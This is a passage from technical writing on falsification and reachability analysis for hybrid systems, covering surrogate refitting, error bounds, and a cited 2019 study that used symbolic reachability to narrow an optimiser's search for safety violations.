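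If the simulation shows that the candidate is not a real failure, the engineer can split the initial set around it and fit a new surrogate to each part. Parts where the margin exceeds the error bound are proved safe, so the engineer can run the remaining simulations on the undecided parts.

Reachability analysis that fails to prove safety can also speed up the search for violations. In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) use it to derive linear constraints on the states, which shrink the optimiser's search space. They report that the search became faster and found violations in more benchmark instances.

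Each refit produces a different surrogate, which needs its own error bound. If that bound is statistical, runs from the search can't be used as calibration data, because the solver selected them for their low predicted robustness. They are still useful for training.
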